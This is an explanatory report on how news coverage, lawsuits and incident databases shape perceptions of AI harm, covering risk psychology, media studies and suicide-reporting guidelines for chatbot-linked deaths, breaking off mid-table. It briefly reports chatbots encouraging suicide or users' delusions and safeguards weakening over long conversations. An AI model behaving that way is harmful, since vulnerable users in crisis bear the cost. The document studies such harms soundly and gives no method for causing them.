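# How public reporting of AI harms shapes perceptions of risk and what developers do about it

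## How a harm becomes news, and what the news leaves out

Public reporting of AI harms consists of the news stories, lawsuits, company disclosures and database entries through which most people learn that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may have hurt someone. The harms range from bad medical advice and financial fraud to sexualised fake images and deaths. Most readers have little other evidence, because users see only their own conversations with a chatbot and the company that runs it holds the rest. Reporting therefore influences how dangerous people think the technology is, and it also puts pressure on developers to change their products. How well it does either depends a good deal on which cases become public.

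### What counts as an incident

An *AI incident* is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system led, or allegedly led, to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. Writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Perset and Aranda (2024) limited "incident" to actual harm, including harm to mental health, and classed near misses as "hazards" in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. Wei and Heim (2025) counted near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and noted that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Two tallies of "AI incidents" can therefore differ widely and both be correct.

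The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, records allegations and does not rule on them. Its editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), counts an AI system as involved if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. A case can meet that test even if the system was one cause among several and the developer broke no law. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists several ways a system can relate to a harm, including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, and overreliance by the user. A headline that "links" a chatbot to a death could mean any of these.

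### From event to headline

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking her heart medicine, follows its advice, and ends up in hospital. Several people have to make choices before a newspaper reports this, and most such events go unreported.

The classic account of how injuries drop out before they become disputes comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the process into naming (realising that one has been injured), blaming (holding somebody responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). Only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most of the others drop out early. The paper's example of naming is asbestosis, which became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation when shipyard workers stopped taking it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would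 leave them short of breath.

The woman's family may attribute the whole episode to her heart. If they find the conversation, they may decide she should have rung her doctor, and people who blame themselves are less likely to complain. The harms that get past this stage will tend to be those where a relative found a written trail and concluded that someone else was at fault. A slow harm with no single bad exchange will mostly go unrecognized.

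Then the family needs a lawyer. Felstiner and colleagues described lawyers as gatekeepers who reject some requests, talk clients out of others, and occasionally enlarge a grievance when they expect a bigger fee. In one study they drew on, lawyers typically persuaded consumers with small claims that the matter was not worth pursuing. A claim stands a better chance if the injury is grave and well documented and the defendant has money. The complaint the lawyer files is one side's account, written to win. Because courts award money for unintentional injuries, litigation also turns a wish for a safer product into a demand for money.

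Reporters then choose which filings to cover. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues observed in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that news media tend to give disproportionate coverage to rare or dramatic risks, and a lawsuit over a death provides a name, a transcript and a defendant. When the death is a suicide, safe-messaging guidelines ask journalists to leave out some of the detail to avoid prompting imitation. A near miss has no victim and usually no lawyer. Among 100 early cases that the AI Incident Database classified, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and the rest were unclear.

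A company usually issues its statement after a reporter calls. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors that an institution's documents can be authoritative about what it said or did but self-protective about responsibility, and that journalism can be more independent but may rely on partial access. The gap in access is widest for numbers, because the developer knows how many people use the product and can search its records for similar conversations, while the reporter may have a single transcript. If the parties settle without an admission of wrongdoing, news reports still call the wrongdoing "alleged".

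When a regulator or legislature acts, the earlier selection can affect what it does. Kasperson and colleagues described the case of ethylene dibromide, a soil and grain fumigant. In 1984, amid public alarm about contaminated food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. The public heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not about those from air.

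Publicity can also prompt more people to report harm. After a Chicago television programme featured a woman who had won damages over a police strip search, hundreds of women called the station with similar stories. The broadcast made them readier to speak about searches that had already happened. A jump in reports after a famous case may therefore reflect more harm, more people reporting past harm, or both. Official tallies that rely on news coverage can have the same problem. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, as Perset and colleagues described it in 2025, found its cases by scanning news outlets.

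### Ten harms, two products

A news story gives readers a numerator, such as one case or ten. To judge a risk, they also need a *denominator*, which is the number of people, conversations or miles among which the counted harms occurred. They need a *base rate* too, which is how often something happens in a whole population.

In a hypothetical example, 1 person in 10,000 has a certain medical emergency each year, whether or not they use a chatbot. Over one year, newspapers report ten such emergencies among the users of each of two chatbots.

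| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 | 10 million |
| Emergencies expected at the base rate | 2 | 1,000 |
| Emergencies in the news | 10 | 10 |
| News cases as a multiple of those expected | 5 | 0.01 |

Product A has five times as many emergencies as would be expected by coincidence. Either something is wrong with it, or it attracts people who were already ill. Product B has ten reported cases, far fewer than would be expected by coincidence, so the reports by themselves don't suggest that it does harm.

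Product B's ten headlines don't show that it is safe, either. About 990 of the 1,000 emergencies expected among its users each year never made the news. If product B raised its users' risk by just 5 percent, it would cause 50 extra emergencies a year, about six times product A's excess of eight, and nobody could pick them out from the other 1,000. The product that raises each user's risk more may not be the one that causes more emergencies, and nobody can tell which is which from ten headlines about each.

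Deaths in air travel per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. A raw count of deaths would hide much of that fall if people flew more. The choice of denominator can also make a harm look rarer. The rate per conversation is always lower than the rate per person, because one person has many conversations.

### Why a vivid case feels common

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed the *availability heuristic*, a shortcut in which people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of them, and the median guess was that the letters appear first twice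 as often as third. Words are easier to think of by their first letter.

The shortcut is often useful because frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. In a later article, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described such heuristics as usually effective but prone to predictable errors. People make these errors when something other than frequency makes a case memorable. Tversky and Kahneman suggested, from common experience rather than an experiment, that many people feel a crash is more likely just after seeing an overturned car by the roadside.

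Another of their examples, closer to the subject of this report, is a clinician who wonders whether a patient who is tired of life will attempt suicide. Attempts are dramatic, so the clinician remembers patients who made one, notices that nearly all were severely depressed, and concludes that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide. This reasoning leaves out the many depressed patients who never did. It is easy to make the same mistake about chatbots. If several people who came to harm had used a chatbot heavily, we can infer little from that without knowing how many heavy users came to no harm and how often the same harm happens to people who don't use chatbots.

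Availability concerns the individual mind, whereas Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain why whole societies react strongly to some hazards that experts rate as minor. They described a process they called the *social amplification of risk*, in which media, institutions and social groups make a hazard seem larger or smaller and so change how people respond to it. In their account, information passes through "stations" such as scientists, public agencies, news media, campaign groups and friends. Each station filters the signals it receives, strengthens or weakens those it keeps, attaches values to them and sends them on. Heavy coverage, open disputes between experts, dramatic presentation and powerful symbols tend to amplify the perceived risk.

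Their leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, they wrote, but the accident brought stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and hardened opposition to nuclear power. By contrast, smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt drew little public concern relative to the damage they did. Public reaction depends heavily on what an event seems to foretell. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains, whereas a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that worse is coming. Chatbots are still new enough that a single case can suggest the same.

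Kasperson and colleagues argued that public reaction can correct technical estimates that multiply probability by damage and leave out fairness, or whether anyone competent is in charge. They did not use "amplification" to mean overreaction, and they denied that there is a "true" risk that society then "distorts". But without some baseline, nobody could say that coverage had got a risk wrong, and their own examples rely on expert assessments to supply one. A workable compromise is to treat the frequency and severity of a harm as facts that coverage can misstate, and how much people ought to mind as a separate question.

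Kasperson and colleagues offered a framework in 1988, when empirical studies of it were only beginning. An early test, *Social amplification of risk*, compared physical consequences, media coverage and public perception across 128 hazard events. Amplification substantially shaped the social and economic impacts, but it varied systematically with the characteristics of the hazard, so the public response was not arbitrary. Experiments came later. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite one from 2015 in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the sense of risk grew along the way.

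### Why a developer responds, and in what manner

The secondary effects can cost the company concerned more than the event itself. Kasperson and colleagues listed lost sales, higher liability and insurance costs, tighter regulation and the erosion of public trust. Investors have reason to care about these effects, since the Three Mile Island accident devastated the utility that owned the plant. Employees do too, and a company has reason to keep their confidence, because when officials resign on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that managers are concealing the risks. Rivals can also suffer. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese, including that made by French producers, fell by over 25 percent. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) based a case for disclosure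 on such incentives. They argued that if outside experts can check developers' safety claims, the less cautious developers will have reason to invest more in safety.

But these pressures depend on what people believe about the product, so a company can respond by trying to change those beliefs, which is easier than changing the product. In Kasperson and colleagues' account, the indirect costs of an accident often depend less on the deaths and injuries than on whether people judge the managers adequate, the process fair and somebody to blame. A company can try to influence those judgments within days by announcing a new advisory board or publishing a pledge. It can also settle a lawsuit without changing the product. Changing how a model behaves is slower and may annoy users who had no complaint, and if the change prevents a harm, that is hard to show to anyone. A company that looks for further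 harm also risks having its findings used against it. Wei and Heim make the related point that the prospect of fines deters firms from reporting voluntarily.

But reassurance works poorly, because it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them, a phrase Kasperson and colleagues took from the physicist Alvin Weinberg. A company caught pretending also gives reporters a better story than the original one. Whether these drawbacks are decisive will vary by company, so each case has to be examined separately.

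A *substantive fix* is a change that measurably reduces the reported harm and lasts after attention fades. A *cosmetic response* is an announcement or change that answers criticism without measurably reducing the harm. Atherton and McGregor's guide would count both as an "incident response", a term it applies to any concrete action taken because of an incident, from investigation to compensation. Four questions help tell them apart.

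1. Did the system's behaviour change on the reported harm? A company can add a help page, or block the exact wording that appeared in the press, while the system goes on giving the same advice to anyone who phrases the request differently.
2. Who measured it? A developer knows its product best and has the most to gain from a good result. An outsider running the same test before and after the change gives stronger evidence. If nobody measured anything, the effect is unknown, which is a different finding from failure.
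3. Did it last? Developers update their systems often, and a later version can undo an earlier repair. A test from the week of the announcement cannot settle this.
4. Did the harm move elsewhere? Users may switch to a less careful service, or a new safeguard may create a danger of its own. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and starting up are the riskiest stages of running one.

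## What news coverage does to people's sense of AI risk

News outlets publish more stories about AI products, investment and regulation than about AI harms, and readers form their sense of the risk from the mixture. Researchers have used language models to sort thousands of these articles by tone and by the harms they mention. This gives a fairly good picture of the coverage up to late 2024, but its effect on readers is harder to establish.

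### The tone of AI stories

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published by 12 news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024, and 4,000 articles on other subjects for comparison. Two language models classified each article as negative, neutral or positive and summed up its moral in a sentence and a few keywords, such as "risk" or "progress".

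In Piper and Pearman's analysis, the predicted probability that an AI story was negative was 33.1 percent in North America and 12.8 to 14.7 percent in the other regions. For stories on other subjects, it was 40.8 percent in North America and 14.9 to 24.5 percent elsewhere. These figures suggest that North American newspapers are negative in general, and slightly less so about AI. North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points when the analysis accounted for sentiment.

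The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 4,000 other articles may not resemble ordinary news, because they came from the same keyword search for AI and either mentioned it in passing or matched by accident (a story about Air India, for instance). In their published sentiment prompts, Piper and Pearman also ask how a story portrays AI, which is an odd question about an article on something else. Finally, controlling for sentiment removes part of what we want to explain. A story about an AI-assisted fraud is negative and carries a warning because of the fraud, so we can't tell from the smaller gap whether a gloomy press culture or the events themselves produced the warnings.

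Before chatbots, the usual complaint was that the press was too positive about AI. Piper and Pearman summarise early studies that found coverage focused far more on productivity and efficiency than on governance or ethics. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 analysis of three decades of New York Times articles on AI, which found that they were more often positive than negative.

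Some of that optimism has lasted, particularly about health. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts about language models in health, published between December 2022 and December 2024. Their tone was positive overall and became more so. News was the most negative of the five channels, but was still neutral on average. Three-quarters of the news articles focused on particular cases, and under a third discussed the wider social context. Problems with the quality of information, such as invented citations, appeared in 78.9 percent of the news articles, but fewer than 3 percent explained how a language model generates its answers.

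Therapy or other mental health support was the health use discussed most often on TikTok (26.5 percent of items) and Reddit (30.7 percent). These two channels were also the least likely to mention risks, so someone who learns from a TikTok video that a chatbot can stand in for a therapist will probably not learn there what can go wrong.

### Which harms get written about

Two studies by the same team looked specifically at harms. The first, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), gathered 31,252 freely available articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using a language model, the researchers identified negative impacts of AI in 12,385 of the articles, about 40 percent, and sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. An article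 could fall into several categories, and the three most prominent ones varied a good deal by country.

| Percentage of articles mentioning | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |

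Harms from the way people interact with AI, such as over-reliance, unsafe use and loss of autonomy, received the least coverage, at 9.3 percent overall. Cases where a chatbot encourages a user's delusions would belong in this category, but the articles end in October 2024, before most of the lawsuits and news stories about them.

Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1 percent of their articles, compared with 36.2 percent for left-leaning outlets, and discrimination or toxic content in 36.1 percent, compared with 24.9 percent. They mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm less often (25.7 percent, compared with 36.7 percent). The right-leaning sample had only about 460 articles.

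Even when right-leaning and left-leaning outlets covered the same category of harm, they often focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour and that police had wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition match. Readers of either could come away believing that AI discriminates, but they would be thinking of different people.

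*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the team's other study, covered 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About half (50.6 percent) mentioned societal risks, mainly economic harm and political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations. Existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, appeared in 7.2 percent and environmental risks in 1.9 percent. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about existential risk than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent) and less about the environment (0.7 against 2.4 percent). The model that sorted the articles scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human coders, compared with 0.90 in the six-country study, and the researchers reported only the six categories it was reasonably good at detecting. Both studies also drew on the same news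 archive over the same period, so the second adds less independent support than its size suggests.

We can't tell from these percentages whether journalists gave a harm too much space. That would require a count of how often each harm happens, which nobody has for most AI harms. Deaths from each cause, by contrast, can be counted from death certificates.

### Murder, heart disease and the newspapers

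In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge how often Americans died of 41 causes. People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also tended to exaggerate dramatic causes, such as homicide, relative to others that killed as many people. Newspapers had a similar slant, and people's estimates were associated with how much coverage a cause received.

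In 1979, Combs and Slovic followed this up by looking more closely at newspapers. They counted about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases together, although diseases killed vastly more people. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long. These findings come from a passage of their paper quoted in *Charting Death*, a later project on the same question.

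News coverage of causes of death is still out of proportion to the number of people they kill. According to *What do we die of?*, from the Catalan newspaper Ara, heart disease causes 29 percent of American deaths but gets 4.1 percent of the New York Times's coverage of causes of death, while terrorism causes less than 0.001 percent of deaths and gets 18 percent of the coverage. Homicide causes less than 1 percent of deaths but gets 52 percent of such coverage on Fox News.

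The association doesn't prove that newspapers cause the misjudgments, though they may well do so. Under Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic, people judge events to be more common when examples come to mind easily, and newspapers supply plenty of memorable examples. But the association would also appear if editors and readers simply found the same deaths gripping, and people also hear about murders from films and neighbours. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that randomly assigns what people read.

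### Experiments with AI stories

Experiments of this kind make up a small part of the research on public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies in this area. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, and 12.4 percent, about 31 studies, used survey experiments.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms. It is the largest experiment on AI news discussed here, with three studies run between February and June 2024 and 10,800 participants, most American and the rest British. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real ones in the style of the New York Times. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as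 bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing.

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was modest, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the evidence for the effect was weak after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

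The studies found little evidence that headlines about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the second study, people who read such headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction. The third and largest study did not reproduce it. In the first study, existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. Participants in the third study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

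Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied the effect of wording. They rewrote explanatory articles so that AI either "thinks" and "decides" or merely runs as software, and the choice made little or no difference to the views of 718 readers. A separate group of 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, these readers had a much more negative view of AI's impact on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe.

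The first of those shifts was very clear. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are if views changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for social impact and about 37 for safety testing. But this part of the experiment had no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering a survey about AI twice. Participants also answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, which further weakens that result. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers who became more negative about AI also became more worried that humans might lose control of it, a central concern in writing about catastrophic risk.

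Good news can change opinions too. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children mobilised them most, and warnings about extinction least. The researchers work for campaigning organisations and wanted to know which messages would get people to act, so their results don't show which ones give people an accurate idea of the risk.

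Reading about AI's dangers can make people more worried in a single sitting, and what a text says seems to matter more than whether it describes AI as a person. How long the worry lasts is less certain. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of longitudinal studies on news in general, which concluded that framing effects persist beyond the first exposure. Outside experiments, readers also see many stories over months and choose which to open, so an experiment with five headlines could understate or overstate the effect of coverage.

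When readers see one family's account of a death, with quotations from the chat, they form a view of how often chatbots do this. This situation matters most for reports of individual harm, but neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues gave people such a story and then asked them to estimate how many users suffer the same harm. The old research on causes of death suggests that people would overestimate how common dramatic harms are, but applying it to chatbots means extrapolating from homicide.

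### What polls can add

Polls have more representative samples than most experiments, but a single poll can't show how news coverage affected people's views. In a US survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41 percent of employed people were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. The survey also found that 49 percent of respondents opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent favoured them, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May. These answers could reflect news coverage, but they could also reflect respondents' experience of using chatbots, talking to colleagues and paying electricity bills.

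*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025 and found that views of AI science had not improved, although more people were using AI. Respondents worried most about unintended consequences. The paper notes that this fits the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but leaves whether one causes the other to future work.

Correlations within a single survey also can't show whether coverage causes concern. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* cites a finding that people who pay more attention to AI content see greater economic risks in it, including job losses. The content may have alarmed them, but a translator who already fears for her job also has good reason to read about AI.

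Polls taken just before and just after a major news event would come closer to measuring the effect of coverage, provided they used the same questions with comparable people. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the coverage from that of the event itself. If a widely used chatbot failed badly and millions of people noticed, opinion would shift even without news coverage.

### Alarm, hype and neglect

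Critics who think coverage exaggerates AI's dangers can point to the research on causes of death and to the gap between experts and the public. Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments, and the experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. But expert opinion is a poor substitute for a count of harms, because people who have built careers on a technology may underrate its dangers, and understanding machine learning doesn't mean knowing how often a chatbot worsens a delusion. Coverage may plausibly exaggerate vivid harms, but for most of them nobody has yet measured whether it does.

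*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that AI companies spread alarm about AI themselves. The paper starts from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's model of moral panics, in which the press sensationalises a minor incident, public figures condemn some marginal group, and the resulting crackdown outlasts the fear. In Luccioni and LaCroix's view, AI reverses this pattern, because the loudest warnings come from the executives and investors of companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Warning that a product could destroy civilisation advertises its power, which attracts capital and gives its makers a say in how governments regulate it. Treating "AI" as a single threatening agent also draws attention away from particular companies and the harm their products do now.

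The commercial incentive is real, but it isn't enough to support the argument, because a profitable warning can still be correct. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention warnings from some of the field's most revered researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures, and not all of these researchers and signatories have a product to sell. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation. ChatGPT drew interest and investment into generative AI, and the faster development that followed made people more concerned about existential risk. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while calling for self-regulation could distract from current harms.

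Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction crowds out ordinary readers' other worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results don't settle whether such talk affects funding or regulators' priorities. Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on public support for regulation suggests that a company hoping to avoid rules would do better with cheerful messages than frightening ones, at least about the environment. Luccioni and LaCroix could reply that the alarm is meant for investors and governments.

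The best evidence for the opposite complaint, that journalists repeat the industry's optimism, comes from the years before ChatGPT and from health coverage since. This complaint and the charge of exaggeration can both be true. A newspaper can run a frightening story about one death and an uncritical one about a diagnostic tool on the same day, and readers won't learn from either story how often the product helps or hurts people.

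Diffuse harms get the least coverage because they seldom produce an event to report. Environmental coverage was under 2 percent in the 27-country study, which surprised Allaham and colleagues given how heated the wider debate about climate policy is. Yet by 2026 about half of Americans opposed a new data centre near them, and Luccioni and LaCroix describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in that year's midterm elections. The press may have covered the issue more after 2024, or people may have learned about it from their electricity bills and local planning disputes, with little help from national news. A slow rise in loneliness or over-reliance among chatbot users would be harder for people to notice.

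## Chatbot-linked suicides in the press, checked against suicide-reporting guidelines

Newspapers have reason to report suicides less fully than most other events, because some kinds of coverage lead to more suicides. Much of the advice in safe-messaging guidelines concerns details that a reporter would normally want, such as the dead person's last messages or a clear reason for the death. Stories about chatbots and suicide often depend on those details. (Anyone who is struggling can call Samaritans free on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or call or text 988 in the United States.)

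### What the guidelines ask of journalists

*Preventing suicide* (2023), from the World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention, gives journalists 14 recommendations. Reporters should say where to find help, give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and tell stories of people who coped. They should take particular care with celebrities' deaths and with bereaved relatives, and recognise that the work can distress journalists too. The other eight recommendations are to avoid prominent or repeated coverage, sensational headlines, language that sensationalises or normalises suicide, single-cause explanations, photographs and recordings, and reporting the method, the location or the details of suicide notes.

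WHO's advice on single-cause explanations and on suicide notes matters most for chatbot stories. It advises against single-cause explanations because suicide always involves many factors, and a reader who shares the named factor may identify with the person who died. The advice on notes also covers final text messages, emails and social media posts. It applies even if the messages or posts are already public, since a news report reaches people who would never have seen the original.

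*Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), from the helpline charity Samaritans, covers similar topics for the UK and Ireland. It advises reporters not to speculate about the "trigger" for a death and warns that young people are more prone to imitation than other age groups. It also urges restraint in reporting inquests, because much of the explicit detail a coroner needs to reach a verdict is unsuitable for a wider audience. The guidelines are advisory, and Samaritans stresses that they are not meant to limit press freedom.

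### Werther and Papageno

The *Werther effect* is a rise in suicides after certain kinds of suicide coverage. It is named after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, who takes his own life. Some readers across Europe were said to have imitated him. The evidence remained anecdotal until 1974, when a study by Phillips compared US suicides in months with and without a front-page article about a suicide. Over 20 years, 33 months had such an article, and suicides rose significantly in 26 of them.

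More than 100 studies have followed. According to WHO, the high-quality ones together suggest that suicides rise by an average of 13 percent in the month or two after sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and that suicides by the reported method rise by about 30 percent. WHO argues that these are additional deaths because suicides don't later fall by a matching amount, as they should if the coverage had only hastened deaths that would have happened anyway.

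These studies are observational, so something other than the coverage could explain part of the rise. But in one Austrian study, suicides increased more in regions where more people received the newspaper that had covered the death, as we would expect if the coverage was responsible.

Few of the people in chatbot stories were famous, so the 13 percent figure can't simply be applied to them. But imitation is more likely when the reader resembles the person in the story, and a story about an isolated young chatbot user will reach many isolated young chatbot users. In a study of US youth suicide clusters, Gould and colleagues found that the first death was often linked to newspaper stories that were more prominent and more detailed, including details such as the existence of a suicide note.

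The *Papageno effect* is a fall in suicides or suicidal thinking after stories about people who got through a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide until others remind him of the alternatives. WHO cites eight randomised trials that found protective effects, and an analysis of trials that found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people.

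There is less evidence that such stories prevent deaths. One study looked at a song by the American rapper Logic about someone who comes close to suicide, gets help and survives. During the 34 days when the song received most attention, the US suicide lifeline had over 9,000 more calls than expected (6.9 percent), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5 percent). Other events in those weeks could have contributed to the fall in suicides.

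### Whether guidelines change what newspapers print

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared the periods before and after a guideline's release. Fourteen of them measured reporting quality. The results are risk ratios, which divide the share of articles that followed a piece of advice after the release by the share that followed it before. If 40% of articles left out the suicide method before the release, a ratio of 1.33 would mean that about 53% did so afterwards.

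Reporting clearly improved at educating the public with accurate information (a ratio of 1.56, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.30 to 1.88) and at leaving out the suicide method (1.33, from 1.15 to 1.53). It also improved at avoiding single-cause explanations (1.16, from 1.02 to 1.33), but this result is less certain because a statistical test suggested that small studies with favourable findings may have inflated it, and because coders must judge whether a story oversimplifies.

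Information on where to find help may have improved most, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure (3.48, from 0.92 to 13.10). Reporting on suicide notes did not improve (0.96, from 0.93 to 1.00). This is discouraging for chatbot stories, which often centre on the quoted conversation.

Only three of the studies measured suicides. Their pooled suicide rate was 3 percent lower after the guidelines, but the interval ran from 16 percent lower to 11 percent higher, so Scotti Requena and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. WHO is more confident, crediting guidelines on reporting subway suicides in Vienna with a 75 percent fall in those suicides and a 20 percent fall in the city's overall suicide rate. But a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The later finding that Austria's guidelines had the most effect where the press cooperated closely is better evidence because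 it compares regions as well as periods.

Several of the researchers who evaluate guidelines also helped write them, and some of the 15 studies are their own. That makes their cautious conclusion about deaths reassuring, but independent evaluations would still be useful.

Ordinary suicide coverage also falls well short of the guidelines. Levi-Belz and Elyoseph (2026), in *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage*, assessed 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French, which scored about 45 percent on average for following WHO's guidelines. After an AI system revised the articles, the average was about 85 percent. Any criticism of chatbot stories has to allow for the low scores of ordinary coverage.

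### Advice on websites and games, but none on chatbots

WHO's guide has an annex on online and social media but no section on chatbots. Samaritans' guidelines don't mention AI, although they date from June 2026, after many lawsuits over chatbot-linked deaths. The charity does discuss chatbots in a briefing on making them safe, published for the British government and Ofcom, the communications regulator. There it warns that safeguards can weaken during long conversations and that in some cases chatbots have encouraged suicide.

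The Public Health Communications Collaborative, an American group that advises health communicators, comes a little closer in *New data on suicide risks among ChatGPT users sparks online debate*. It suggests giving the public accurate information about the benefits and risks of using AI for mental health, along with free or low-cost sources of help and the warning signs of suicide. This is sensible advice for a health department, but it doesn't cover how a reporter should handle a chat log.

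The nearest precedent is Samaritans' 2019 advice on websites and online games. Newspapers had been warning parents about online "challenges" that supposedly drove children to self-harm, although there was no officially confirmed evidence of a link. HoldtheFrontPage's *Charity issues warning over journalists naming websites linked to suicide* reported that Samaritans asked journalists to give general advice on online safety without naming particular sites or games. The charity said speculative stories often publicised what they warned about and drew more people to it. It also asked reporters to check whether a claimed link came from an official source or was just someone's opinion.

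The request to check the source applies equally to chatbots, but the advice not to name the product fits less well. Hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT, so a story about it doesn't introduce readers to something obscure. Withholding the name would also protect the company and leave parents unable to tell whether their child uses the same service. The argument that naming a product advertises it is stronger for a small companion app that few people have heard of, particularly if the article describes its lack of safeguards. It is stronger still for techniques users have found to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A reporter should treat these like a suicide method, because printing them gives a reader in crisis something to try.

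### Seventy-one articles about 36 cases

The most detailed study of this coverage is Chung, Bernier and Hudon's *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026). They searched Google News for articles in English or French that described a specific case in which someone's mental health deteriorated around the time of chatbot use. They screened the first 100 results for each query and found 214 articles, of which 71 met their criteria. The 71 articles covered 36 cases, and American outlets published 48 of the articles. Two coders read each article and settled disagreements by discussion.

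Some entries were blank, so the totals in the table vary.

| Feature of the coverage | Articles | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gave crisis resources, such as a helpline | 18 | 71 |
| Had an alarmist headline | 29 | 71 |
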